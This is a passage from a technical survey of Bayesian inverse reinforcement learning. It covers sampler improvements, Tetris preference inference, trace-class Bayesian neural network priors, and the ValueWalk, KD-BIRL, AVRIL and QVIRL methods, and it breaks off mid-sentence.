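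The regression then estimates the noise scale and the overall level along with the state values. The algorithm divides the state values by the estimated noise scale and subtracts their average, which restores σ = 1 and the zero sum. In the example of fifty identical choices, the estimated noise scale typically varies by about 10% from round to round. If D is 50, that variation moves it by about 5 in a single round instead of 0.3. The translation helps because state values that must sum to zero can't all rise when the noisy values happen to be high. The plain regression has to distort individual state values to fit the noisy ones, while the expanded regression can raise the common level. These changes require only a couple of extra random numbers per round.

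To test the moves, Singh and colleagues simulated 50 decisions in an MDP with seven states and three actions, using flat priors. They ran the sampler with the scale move, with the translation move and with both. All three versions gave a posterior mean of about −8.4 for the seventh state. The plain sampler ran for a million rounds and averaged −3.56 over the second half of the run. Its estimates for the other six states were also far off, even though it started from values of 10 and the improved versions started from 100. In this test the translation move helped more than the scale move.

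The bound of Ascolani and Zanella helps explain the failure, since it grows without limit as the prior becomes flatter and so gives no guarantee for a flat one. A plot of the plain sampler's output showed that it hadn't settled. Someone who looked only at the average might have thought half a million samples were enough.

A theorem shows that parameter expansion never makes the estimates less precise, but it assumes exact draws in the first step, which the accept-or-reject scheme doesn't provide. The moves also don't fix every case of slow sampling. Zens and colleagues tried the scale move on 10,000 yes-or-no observations, only two of them positive, and the sampler was still very inefficient. Their remedy shifts the noisy values relative to the threshold between yes and no, whereas the translation move of Singh and colleagues shifts all actions equally and leaves the differences between them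 unchanged. Sampling could therefore still be slow for an expert who nearly always makes the same choice.

Small records no longer require the random walk. Fasano and Durante (2020), in *A Class of Conjugate Priors for Multinomial Probit Models*, prove that a Gaussian prior combined with this kind of likelihood gives a posterior from a known family, the unified skew-normal distributions. An algorithm can draw independent samples from this posterior, so there is no need to check whether a walk has settled. Each sample requires a draw from a truncated Gaussian with one dimension for every action that the expert turned down. The seven-state test needs 100 dimensions, but a hundred decisions with dozens of actions each would need thousands. Fasano and Durante recommend the method for small to moderate amounts of data.

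### Features instead of states

A separate coefficient for each state becomes impractical when there are very many states. Singh and colleagues then write the value function as a weighted sum of a few features:

V(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θ_K f_K(s)

Each feature f, or basis function, is a known function of the state, and the weights θ are the new unknowns. The model is still a regression, and its covariates are the expected values of the features after an action. Geweke and Keane's polynomial for the future part of a career's value applies the same idea. V can no longer shift by a constant unless one of the features is constant, so the weights need no zero-sum constraint and the sampler uses only the scale move.

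Singh and colleagues applied this to Tetris, in which blocks of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a board. The player rotates each block and moves it sideways before it falls, and any completely filled row disappears. Their board had 30 rows and 10 columns, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to fill its squares. They described a board by three features: the height of the highest occupied square, the number of holes (empty squares with an occupied one above them in the same column), and unevenness (the sum of squared height differences between neighbouring columns). The covariates for each placement are the three features of the resulting board. The features don't include the next block, because it is random and the player can't influence it.

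### Simulated players

The first experiment used three simulated players with known weights.

| Height | Holes | Unevenness | Style of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −15 | −1 | Keeps the upper part of the board clear |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Encloses many gaps in a zigzag pattern |
| −20 | 0 | 1 | Builds towers |

Each player made 500 moves. Singh and colleagues inferred the weights from the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 and tried to predict the last 400. For each move, they used every posterior sample, with fresh noise, to choose a placement, and predicted the placement chosen most often. Predictions improved with more data, and the plotted error rates for these players lie between 0 and 40%. On an open board, a random guess would be wrong about 95% of the time, even if rotations that produce the same board count as one placement. If they count as separate actions, some of the recorded errors are harmless,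 since rotating a square block doesn't change the resulting board.

The posteriors had substantial probability near the true weights, but they could be wide. After 50 moves, the samples of the first player's hole weight were spread widely enough to need an axis from −50 to 0, although the true weight was −15. With σ = 1, a player with that weight practically never accepts an extra hole when an otherwise equal placement avoids it. A weight of −30 would lead to almost the same moves, so the moves are better evidence of the ratios between the weights than of their size.

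Singh and colleagues also let the inferred model play. When inferred from 100 of the first player's moves, the model survived for 250 steps in 80 of 100 games. The original player survived all 500 of its steps, though this was a single run. The model imitated the player well given so few moves, but losing one game in five is still a noticeable difference.

### A human player

A human player's true weights are unknown, so the method can be tested only by how well it predicts the player's moves. Singh and colleagues again recorded 500 moves and used up to 100 of the earlier ones to predict the last 400. The plotted error rates lie between 20% and 65%, clearly worse than for the simulated players but far better than chance. After 50 moves, the sampled weights ranged from −3 to 0 for height, −4 to 0 for holes and −0.2 to 0 for unevenness, so this player seems to have disliked all three, as one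 would expect.

These weights are much smaller than those of the first simulated player, but the human may have cared just as much about holes. Since σ is fixed at 1, weights measure preferences relative to the noise, and anything the three features leave out counts as noise. Suppose a player keeps the column at the edge empty for the long straight block. A gap four squares deep adds 16 to the unevenness score. The model has no feature for this plan, so the fitted weights make the player look less bothered by unevenness, or more erratic, than they really are. The held-out moves are a better check on the features than fitting to more moves, which would narrow the posterior around the best-fitting weights without showing that anything was missing.

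### Less time to decide

In the last experiment, a human player had limited time for each move. If the player took too long, the block fell without being turned or moved, and the record contained no decision. The player faced the same sequence of 100 blocks under each limit, and made 100 decisions with 10 seconds per block, 72 with 5 seconds, 55 with 3 and 17 with 1.

The posteriors narrowed as the number of decisions grew, as expected. If nothing else had changed, a posterior from 100 decisions should be about 2.4 times narrower than one from 17. The location also changed, and Singh and colleagues call the difference between the 10-second and 5-second results striking and attribute it to the 28 additional decisions.

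Some of the shift could be chance, because the two games are separate samples of play. But the time limit may also have changed the play. A hurried player probably makes more mistakes, and with σ fixed at 1 this pulls all the weights towards zero. The missing decisions are also unlikely to be random, since hard placements take longer and every missed block leaves a worse board for the next decision. Singh and colleagues could have separated these effects by running the sampler on 72 of the 100 decisions from the slow game. If the posterior had widened without moving, the shift would have come from the time limit rather than the amount of data.

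### Where the method applies

Tetris suits this method unusually well. The rules determine exactly which board follows each placement, so the transition probabilities are known. In many other problems the observer would have to estimate them, and the resulting errors in the covariates would distort the inferred values. Singh and colleagues say that their approach can be generalised to unknown transitions, but they don't test this. The sampler also draws a noisy value for every available action at every recorded decision, which is easy for a few dozen placements but impossible for a steering wheel that can turn to any angle, unless the observer first reduces the angles to a finite list.

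The features are the hardest requirement, because someone has to know in advance what the player might care about. Tetris had a long history in control research, so Singh and colleagues could take two of their three features from earlier programs that learned to play it. For problems with continuous states and no such history, Sell and Singh replace the hand-picked features with a neural network.

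## Continuous state spaces

When the state is continuous, such as a car's position and speed, the value function V assigns a value to every point in a continuous space, but a record of behaviour contains only finitely many states. The expert will probably never visit exactly the same state twice. If the prior treated the values of different states as independent, fifty observed decisions would give no information about the value of a new state, however close it was to one the expert had visited.

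An observer could divide each state variable into intervals to get a finite list of states again, but the list quickly becomes too long as variables are added. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 cells and 17 variables give 10¹⁷. The alternative is a prior over functions in which nearby states usually have similar values, so a decision in one state is also evidence about its neighbours.

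### Gaussian processes for rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put such a prior on the reward. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between any two of them. Levine and colleagues describe each state by features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the distance to the nearest police car, and use the kernel

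k(x, x′) = c exp(−½ Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here c is the variance of the reward at a single point, and the weight wᵢ sets how much feature i matters. If two states differ by 1 in a single feature with weight 1, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61. With a weight of 0.01 the correlation is 0.995, so the reward hardly depends on that feature. The algorithm learns the weights from the expert's behaviour. The resulting reward can represent preferences that a weighted sum of features cannot, such as driving fast except near the police.

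Levine and colleagues use the maximum entropy choice model, so for each candidate reward function they have to solve a version of the Bellman equation, with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) in place of the maximum. Averaging over the reward functions the Gaussian process allows would require an integral with no closed form. Ordinary Gaussian process regression avoids this problem because its data are noisy measurements of the function itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015), which adds layers to learn better features, would require the same integral.

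Levine and colleagues store rewards only at a small set of inducing points, taken from the recorded paths and some random states. For all other states, the algorithm uses the Gaussian process's mean prediction given the stored rewards and ignores the variance, which removes the integral. An optimiser then looks for the most probable stored rewards and kernel parameters. The computation grows with the cube of the number of inducing points but only linearly with the number of states.

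A prior on the kernel parameters stops the optimiser from returning a reward of zero everywhere, a solution Ng and Russell also had to avoid. Without the prior, the density of the Gaussian process would become infinite as the stored rewards and c shrink to zero together. The objective can still have several peaks, so Levine and colleagues restart the search from random points.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells near objects of two particular colours, negative in cells near the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. Given 16 or more eight-step paths, the method inferred rewards that led to plans as good as those for the true reward, and it consistently beat a maximum entropy method with linear rewards. In a highway simulator, where the expert avoided speeding near police, its advantage was modest on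 the original road when the features were discrete, but large on new roads. They deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and expect little advantage where good linear features are already known.

The features in these tests could be continuous, but the states still had to be listed for the planning step. The method also returns a single reward function, not a posterior. Levine and colleagues leave using the variance to future work. Ignoring it hides the most uncertainty in states unlike any inducing point, where a cautious learner most needs to know about it. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) avoids listing the states by using the gradient and curvature of the reward along the recorded paths, but its method also returns a single best-fitting reward function.

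### A series prior for the value function

Sell and Singh put the prior on V, which avoids planning, as it does when the states can be listed. They assume that each action leads to one known next state. The likelihood then depends on V only at the states the expert could have reached in one step, so a record of 100 decisions among eight actions requires 800 evaluations of V.

The standard prior for this purpose extends the idea of writing V as a weighted sum of features. Instead of a few features chosen by hand, it uses an endless list of all-purpose ones:

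V(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + θ₃f₃(x) + …

For a single state variable between 0 and 1, the features can be the waves sin(2πkx) and cos(2πkx) for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The weights θ have independent Gaussian priors, with variance 1/k^α for frequency k. The resulting series is called a Karhunen-Loève expansion. It defines a proper random function if the variances of all the weights have a finite sum (the trace-class condition). With α = 2, which Sell and Singh use, the first ten frequencies account for 94% of the total variance, so dropping the rest loses little. A larger α suppresses the high-frequency waves more strongly and makes V smoother.

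The number of weights grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A feature of two variables is the product of one wave in each, and every combination needs its own weight, so N features per variable require N² weights for two variables and Nᵈ for d variables. Ten frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, give N = 20, which means 400 weights for two variables and about 10²² for 17.

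Choosing other waves wouldn't solve this. Sell and Singh cite a theorem that the number of basis terms needed to approximate a function of d variables to within ε is proportional to ε^(−d/p), where p measures the function's smoothness. If p = 2, making the approximation ten times more accurate takes ten times as many terms for two variables, but about 300 million times as many for 17.

For their comparisons in 17 dimensions, Sell and Singh therefore simplify the series to a sum of functions of one or two variables. With N = 20, this takes 17 × 20 weights for the single variables and 136 × 400 for the pairs, a manageable total of 54,740. But the simplified series cannot represent a joint effect of three variables, such as when the value of a runner's position depends on the combination of a leg's angle, the leg's speed and the body's height.

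### A network whose later nodes matter less

A neural network doesn't need a fixed list of features. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh. The last node omits the nonlinear function, and its output is V. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights and biases have a prior distribution, which makes V a random function.

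The standard prior gives all weights in a layer the same variance, inversely proportional to the number of nodes, so every weight in a very wide layer is close to zero. The variance has to shrink as the layer widens because the outputs would otherwise grow without limit. Adding nodes therefore changes the prior on the existing weights.

Sell and Singh's trace-class prior instead makes the variances shrink along each layer. The weight from node j of one layer to node i of the next has variance

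κ/(ij)^α

where α is greater than 1. The biases have variance κ/i^α, and so do the weights from the state variables to node i of the first layer, so that no state variable gets special treatment. In the experiments κ = 2 and α = 1.5. The weight between the first nodes of two layers then has a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.045 between the tenth nodes and 0.0014 between the hundredth.

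This is why the prior remains well defined at infinite width. The input to node j has variance at most a constant times 1/j^α, and tanh never increases a number's magnitude. Each weight leading out of the node contributes another factor of 1/j^α. Node j therefore adds at most a constant times 1/j^(2α) to the variance of a node in the next layer, and the sum of these contributions is finite even over infinitely many nodes. With α = 1.5, the bound for the hundredth node is a millionth of the bound for the first. Sell and Singh prove that the infinite network is well defined whenever α > ½. Their sampling algorithm needs the stronger condition α > 1, which makes the prior trace-class. They also prove that the expected squared difference between the values of two states is at most a constant times the squared distance between them, so nearby states tend to have similar values.

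Each extra state variable adds only one weight per node in the first layer. A network with three layers of 100 nodes has 20,601 parameters for two state variables and 22,101 for 17.

The unequal variances also make the parameters easier to identify. In a standard network, exchanging two nodes of the same layer along with all their weights changes neither V nor the prior density. Three layers of ten nodes therefore have about 5 × 10¹⁹ equally probable parameter settings that give the same function. The trace-class prior assigns these settings different probabilities.

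### A random walk that respects the prior

Sell and Singh use MCMC to sample the posterior over thousands of weights, which requires carefully designed proposals. Suppose an ordinary random walk changes each of 20,601 weights by a random amount, typically a tenth of the weight's prior standard deviation. From a typical starting point, these changes make the weights about 0.5% larger overall. Across so many weights, this lowers the prior density by a factor of about e¹⁰³, so the walk would almost never accept a proposal. Smaller steps would raise the acceptance rate, but they would have to keep shrinking as the network grew.

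*MCMC Methods for Functions* (2012) describes a proposal that avoids this, called preconditioned Crank-Nicolson (pCN). It shrinks the current weights u slightly and then adds a fraction of w, a fresh draw from the prior:

u′ = √(1 − b²) u + b w

The step size b lies between 0 and 1. If u has the prior variance then so does u′, because (1 − b²) + b² = 1. The prior therefore cancels from the acceptance rule, and the walk moves to u′ with probability

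min(1, P(D|u′)/P(D|u))

With b = 0.1, the proposal keeps 99.5% of each weight and adds a tenth of a new draw. If the log-likelihood falls from −40 to −41.5, the walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.22. With no data, it would accept every proposal.

Under the trace-class prior, adding nodes hardly changes V, so it hardly changes the likelihood or the acceptance rate. But the walk can still be slow in directions that the data don't constrain. With b = 0.1, it needs about 200 accepted moves in those directions to lose most of its correlation with its starting point.

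Sell and Singh also try a version called pCNL, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood to push proposals towards better-fitting weights. Their proof that it works at infinite width requires a bounded gradient, which the probit model doesn't have. They therefore pass V through a function that levels off at extreme values.

### Reducing the likelihood to one integral

Each step of the walk requires computing the probit probability of every recorded decision. With eight actions, each probability is in general an eight-dimensional integral, and a grid with 50 points per dimension would have about 4 × 10¹³ points. Because Sell and Singh assume independent noise, they can use the earlier one-dimensional probit formula, with the values of the next states in place of Q*. A grid of 50 points is then enough for any number of actions.

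The gradient for pCNL follows from the same formula and backpropagation through the network. Since adding a constant to V changes nothing, the derivatives with respect to the values of the next states should sum to zero. Numerical integration makes the sum slightly different from zero, and the errors can accumulate, so Sell and Singh correct the derivatives to make them sum to zero.

### Two experts written in code

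In the first task, mountain car, an underpowered car has to reach a flag on a hill. It must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the actions are to push left, push right or do nothing. The expert was a textbook formula that gives an optimal action in every state. Sell and Singh recorded 250 of its decisions and kept every fifth, which left 50.

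In the second task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a 17-dimensional state has to move to the right as fast as possible without using too much force. The expert was an existing control program whose actions each consist of six continuous numbers. Sell and Singh restricted it to the first eight actions it chose, replacing each later action with the nearest of those eight. They report that this hardly changed the runner's behaviour. The record contained 100 decisions, with a restart every 25 steps.

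They first tested on mountain car whether the sampler still works with wider networks. For each network type they kept b fixed and ran pCN for three hours at each width.

| Nodes per layer | Parameters | Accepted, trace-class | Accepted, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 261 | 22.8% | 21.2% |
| 30 | 1,981 | 23.5% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 5,301 | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 20,601 | 23.9% | 2.2% |

The acceptance rate of the trace-class network stays level, as the theory predicts. Smaller steps would raise the standard network's rate, but the walk would then need more of them.

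Sell and Singh next turned each posterior into a policy. On mountain car, they averaged 1,000 samples of V and used the average to control the car in 100 runs. A run failed if the car hadn't reached the flag within 200 steps. For HalfCheetah, they compared the learner's choices with the expert's in 100 new states, where random guessing would match the expert 12.5% of the time.

| | Series prior | Standard network | Trace-class network |
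|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, failures with pCN | 34 | 81 | 23 |
| Mountain car, failures with pCNL | 24 | 80 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, correct action, single samples | 20.1% | 18.1% | 32.1% |
| HalfCheetah, correct action, posterior mean | 25% | 20% | 42% |

On mountain car, the trace-class network is clearly better than the standard network but not clearly better than the series prior. The series prior led to 34 failures with one sampler and 24 with the other, even though the posterior is the same for both, so a difference of about ten failures means little. One would expect the network to have no clear advantage over the series with only two state variables, because a series still needs few parameters. It used 224 here, compared with 261 for the network.

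In 17 dimensions the trace-class network has an advantage. With 100 test states, the standard error of the difference between 42% and 25% is between six and seven percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, because all the test states came from a single run and neighbouring states are similar. The network also used fewer parameters, 411 compared with 8,730 for the series.

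The posterior mean does better than single samples because averaging removes errors that differ from one sample to the next. (The comparison isn't exact, since the means came from smaller models.)

### How good is the imitation?

In absolute terms the imitation is poor. The learner crashes out of about a quarter of its mountain car runs, although the expert is an optimal policy. In HalfCheetah it disagrees with the expert in 58% of states. Some disagreements may be harmless, because two of the eight actions can be nearly equally good. But a learner that always repeated the expert's most common action would usually beat the 12.5% agreement expected by chance, and Sell and Singh report neither this baseline nor a policy cloned from the same 100 decisions. Their results show that one prior is better than two others for this likelihood, but not that inferring V imitates the expert better than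 copying its actions does.

The noise model may account for some of the errors. Both experts always take the action that counts as correct, but the likelihood assumes that they choose with noise of σ = 0.1. Sell and Singh also add this noise when the learner acts, so the learner makes mistakes that the experts never made. They don't report how the learner performs without the added noise.

A fixed σ causes a further problem when time steps are short. One push barely changes a car's position and velocity, so all actions lead to nearby states, and a smooth V gives these states similar values. If the next states under two actions differ by 1% of the range of one variable, and V rises by 3 over the whole range, their values differ by 0.03. With σ = 0.1, the expert would then pick the better action only 58% of the time under the model. V would have to be much steeper to explain an expert who always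 picks it. The choice of σ is therefore also an assumption about how steep V is, and if the time step were halved, the same σ would require an even steeper V to explain the same behaviour.

The experiments provide less evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Sell and Singh plot the posterior values of the actions in five mountain car states. All three priors leave the best action uncertain in three of the states and clearly favour pushing left in the other two. In the one HalfCheetah state they plot, both networks rank the correct action highest and the series doesn't. These plots don't test calibration, which would require checking over many states whether actions with a posterior probability of 90% are correct 90% of the time.

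### Relaxing the assumptions

With random transitions, an action can lead to several next states, so the observer needs the expected value over them. Estimating each expectation from 100 simulator draws would raise the number of network evaluations per step of the HalfCheetah walk from 800 to 80,000. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues proposed a sampler that works with the parameters of a continuous Q function instead. It uses the Bellman equation to compute the implied rewards at a chosen set of points, so the observer can put the prior on rewards. A Gaussian process can then extend the inferred rewards to other states. The variational method that Bajgar and colleagues published in 2026 also allows random transitions.

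Sell and Singh leave continuous actions as an open problem. Reducing six continuous controls to eight fixed combinations worked for the cheetah, but a task that needs finer control would require many more combinations, each of which adds a factor to the likelihood integral.

*Multilevel Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Chada, Jasra and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation needed by combining networks of different widths. The method estimates the posterior mean of V mostly with narrow networks, which need less computation, and uses fewer samples from wider ones to estimate the correction at each doubling of the width. If the weight variances shrink fast enough, the computation needed to reach a given mean squared error is inversely proportional to that error, the best possible rate for methods of this type. In a regression test, the method cut computation about tenfold at the smallest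 error. Chada and colleagues found a similar pattern on HalfCheetah, using the same likelihood with eight actions, deterministic transitions and a fixed σ, now 0.01. They measured error against a more accurate computation of the same posterior, so their result is about the speed of the calculation, not the quality of the imitation.

Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, save time by treating only part of the network as uncertain. They first train an ordinary network, then sample a small number of weights. Their main test was to recover a sine curve from 100 noisy points, with 13 or 46 weights sampled. Running a small Bayesian network alongside the trained one produced four to six times as many effectively independent samples per second as a fully Bayesian network, but it was overconfident. A design that spread the uncertain weights through all the layers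 gave intervals about as reliable as the full network's, but was hardly any faster. The faster design is therefore a poor fit for an observer who wants the posterior in order to know how sure to be. Carter and Sell didn't test either design on a control task.

Sell and Singh also leave open whether the posterior contracts, that is, concentrates around the true function as data accumulate. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) proves contraction for other problems, namely regression and yes-or-no outcomes. Up to logarithmic factors, the error shrinks as n^(−p/(2p + d)), where n is the number of observations and p again measures smoothness. Here d is the number of state variables or, if the true function is a composition of simpler ones, the number of inputs of the hardest component. With p = 2, halving the error takes about 1,400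 times as much data if d = 17, but only eight times as much if d = 2. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) proves nearly optimal rates for networks whose width is random. In one of its simulations, the average error fell from 0.085 with 64 observations to 0.010 with 2,048.

An equivalent theorem for an expert's choices would have to allow for what can't be inferred from choices, such as a constant added to V. It would also need an expert who makes mistakes at the assumed rate, and the two coded experts never make mistakes. If V ranks every action correctly, multiplying it by a number greater than 1 therefore always raises the likelihood of their choices, and only the prior limits its scale. More data would keep pushing the inferred values further apart instead of converging on the true ones.

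## Larger problems without repeated planning

Sell and Singh avoided planning by putting the prior on V, but gave up a prior on rewards. An observer can keep the reward prior and still avoid planning by starting from Q*, since the inverse Bellman map recovers the reward from Q* in a single pass. Computing Q* from the reward can take almost 700 passes to reduce the error a thousandfold when γ = 0.99. The difference is even larger when the problem doesn't fit in a table and planning means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such training can take hours, and that a sampler like PolicyWalk would have to repeat it thousands of times.

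### Sampling Q-values while keeping a prior on rewards

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues reversed the order of PolicyWalk's calculations. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a table of Q-values and uses the inverse Bellman map to compute the corresponding reward function. It then multiplies the prior at that reward function by the likelihood at those Q-values. Each table it keeps has a corresponding reward function, so it produces samples of both rewards and Q-values.

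These calculations are also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves that the acceptance rule seldom rejects. Bajgar and colleagues timed it on three grids, measuring the seconds needed for one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw.

| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
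|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the better moves make PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and avoiding planning gives a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the rewards sampled by PolicyWalk and ValueWalk. The expert always headed for the exit, which could mean that the exit was rewarding or that the other cells were unpleasant. The posterior included both possibilities, so some samples gave the exit a negative reward, but only together with negative rewards elsewhere.

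A prior density on rewards needs a correction before it applies to Q-values, because the map between them stretches some regions and squeezes others. For finite problems, ValueWalk uses

p(Q) = p(R) · det(I − γP̄)

where P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next under the best policy for Q. In the bus example, the determinant is 0.69 if the best policy sends in worn buses and 0.375 if it runs them forever. A sampler that omitted it would give the second kind of reward function 1.8 times too much weight relative to the first. In general, the omission favours rewards that keep the expert going round in loops.

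Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice, though this may depend on the problem. With γ = 0.9, a policy that stays forever in each of five states has a determinant 100,000 times smaller than one that leads from all five straight to an exit. The data often rule out one of these policies, but they may not. The published correction is also slightly inexact. ValueWalk replaces the maximum with a smooth weighted average to get a gradient, so P̄ varies continuously with Q, and the formula omits this variation.

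For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a Q-network and omits the determinant. Many weight settings can give the same rewards at the points where the algorithm computes them, so the map from weights to rewards isn't one-to-one and the change-of-variables formula doesn't apply. The algorithm instead multiplies the reward prior by the likelihood and treats the product as a density over weights. As an unintended result, the effective prior on rewards also depends on how many weight settings produce each Q-function. The proof that ValueWalk samples from the true posterior covers only the finite version.

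The continuous version still reached the expert's level on three standard control tasks, and needed fewer demonstrations than competing methods to do so. It took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for Chan and van der Schaar's method.

### Learning the likelihood from solved tasks

Another way to avoid planning is to use tasks that somebody has already solved. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the observer has records of experts pursuing known rewards and wants to infer the unknown reward of a new expert. Their example is medicine, where clinical notes may state the goal of a treatment. They estimate the likelihood by kernel density estimation:

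P(s, a|R) ≈ Σⱼ K(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) K′(R; Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(R; Rⱼ)

Each sum runs over the old decisions. The kernels K and K′ are close to their maximum for similar inputs and fall towards zero as the inputs move apart. The behaviour predicted for a candidate reward therefore resembles that of earlier experts with similar rewards. The formula contains no Q*, so sampling from the posterior requires no planning.

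Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as the number of old decisions grows, and that the posterior then concentrates on the rewards that explain the new expert's behaviour equally well. The proof requires old tasks whose rewards cover the whole space of possible rewards, a demanding condition that their smallest experiment doesn't meet. In a grid of four cells, the new expert's reward was 1 in the fourth cell and 0 elsewhere, while the old experts had been rewarded in the first cell or in the second. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated likelihood of a candidate reward then depends only on the difference between its values in the first two cells. The new expert's behaviour therefore can't provide evidence about the rewards in the third and fourth cells, so the narrow posteriors reported there must come from something else, such as the prior.

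Covering the space also becomes harder with each additional unknown reward. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in several other cells. Mandyam and colleagues therefore switch to rewards with only a few weights. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features. With records from four earlier tasks and fewer than 1,000 decisions from the new one, their method gave policies at least as good as Chan and van der Schaar's. This is useful for a hospital with many documented treatment goals, but an observer without such records would have to create them by planning for many rewards in advance.

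### AVRIL: one Q-function for many rewards

Chan and van der Schaar wanted a method for intensive care, where the observer has only the records, with no simulator and no transition probabilities. Their method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), uses variational inference. It looks for the distribution q(R) that is closest to the posterior within a simple family, here a Gaussian for each reward, with a mean and variance given by a neural network. The standard way to find it is to maximise

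E[log P(D|R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

The expectation is over rewards drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q differs from the prior p. But each reward drawn from q has its own Q*, so computing the first term still requires planning for every sampled reward.

AVRIL replaces those many Q-functions with one. It trains a single network Q alongside q by maximising, over all recorded steps from (s, a) to (s′, a′),

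Σ [log P(a|s, Q) − KL(q(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a))) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))]

The first term fits Q to the expert's choices through the Boltzmann model and on its own would amount to behavioural cloning. The last term is large when the reward that Q implies for this step, by the Bellman equation, is likely under q. It therefore ties the two networks together, with a strength set by λ. The constraint is soft because the implied reward may differ from the mean of q, with a penalty. All the states and actions in the sum come from the record, including the expert's next action a′.

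AVRIL predicted clinicians' held-out ventilator decisions in intensive-care records about as well as the best pure imitation methods. All the methods scored between 0.904 and 0.920 on a measure of how well they ranked ventilated patients above others, where 0.5 is chance. AVRIL also produced a reward that can be inspected. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average.

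### Why AVRIL is too sure

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call AVRIL's use of a single Q-function "theoretically suspect", because one Q-function cannot reflect a whole distribution of rewards. Many Q-functions explain a short record of behaviour about equally well, and each implies a different reward. The width of the true posterior comes largely from these differences, but AVRIL leaves them out because it picks one Q-function and centres its uncertainty between the reward that function implies and the prior mean.

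The expert's choices affect only the first term of the objective, which doesn't contain q. For a single reward with a standard normal prior, the other two terms therefore determine the variance. If the implied reward is zero, a variance of 1 − λ maximises them. This is 0.9 for λ = 0.1 and 0.5 for λ = 0.5, and for λ = 1 or more the variance collapses to zero. The number of observations doesn't change this, because seeing the same decision a hundred times repeats both terms a hundred times, so the same variance still maximises them. If several constraint terms share one reward, the variance collapses at a smaller λ.

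Bajgar and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2026 on a grid of nine cells. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With λ = 0.5, the standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight cells. With λ = 0.2, the result fell in between, but the standard deviation was still below 0.2 in five cells where exact sampling gave standard deviations between 40 and 64.

In a grid test by Chan and van der Schaar, AVRIL's uncertainty was lower in states the expert had visited and high in those it hadn't, because only the prior influences the approximate posterior q there. This can suggest where to collect more data, but a 95% interval can't be relied on to contain the true reward 95% of the time.

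If we don't need uncertainty estimates, we can drop q. *IQ-Learn* (2021), by Garg and colleagues, trains a single soft Q-function and computes the reward from it with a soft version of the inverse Bellman map. "Soft" means that a smooth log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. Shaping still leaves the reward ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that the main part of the objective is the same for all shaped versions of a reward, so a regulariser picks one of them.

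### QVIRL: a Gaussian over Q*

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues introduced Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which keeps AVRIL's speed but restores the uncertainty about Q*. It approximates the posterior over Q* with a Gaussian. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. State-action pairs with similar embeddings have highly correlated Q-values. Without these correlations, the implied rewards would look far too uncertain.

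The inverse Bellman map turns this distribution into one over rewards, but it contains the maximum over next actions, and the maximum of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the larger one is exactly

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), with ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

where ω is the standard deviation of their difference. A similar formula gives the variance. Suppose the two actions for a worn bus have means of 8 and 7 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The better action then has an expected value of 8.20 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Clark's method treats this maximum as Gaussian, compares it with a third action, and so on. A simpler alternative takes the action with the highest mean, which gives 8 and 1 here. It is worst when several actions are close, and it then overestimates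 the current reward because it underestimates the future.

The likelihood requires another approximation, since the Boltzmann probability has to be averaged over the uncertain Q-values. With two actions, QVIRL uses

P(a) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ/√(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

where Δ is the difference between the mean values and v is the variance of the difference. For the worn bus with β = 1, the probability of sending it in falls from 0.73 if the values are known to 0.69 if they are as uncertain as above.

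The network then learns by minimising

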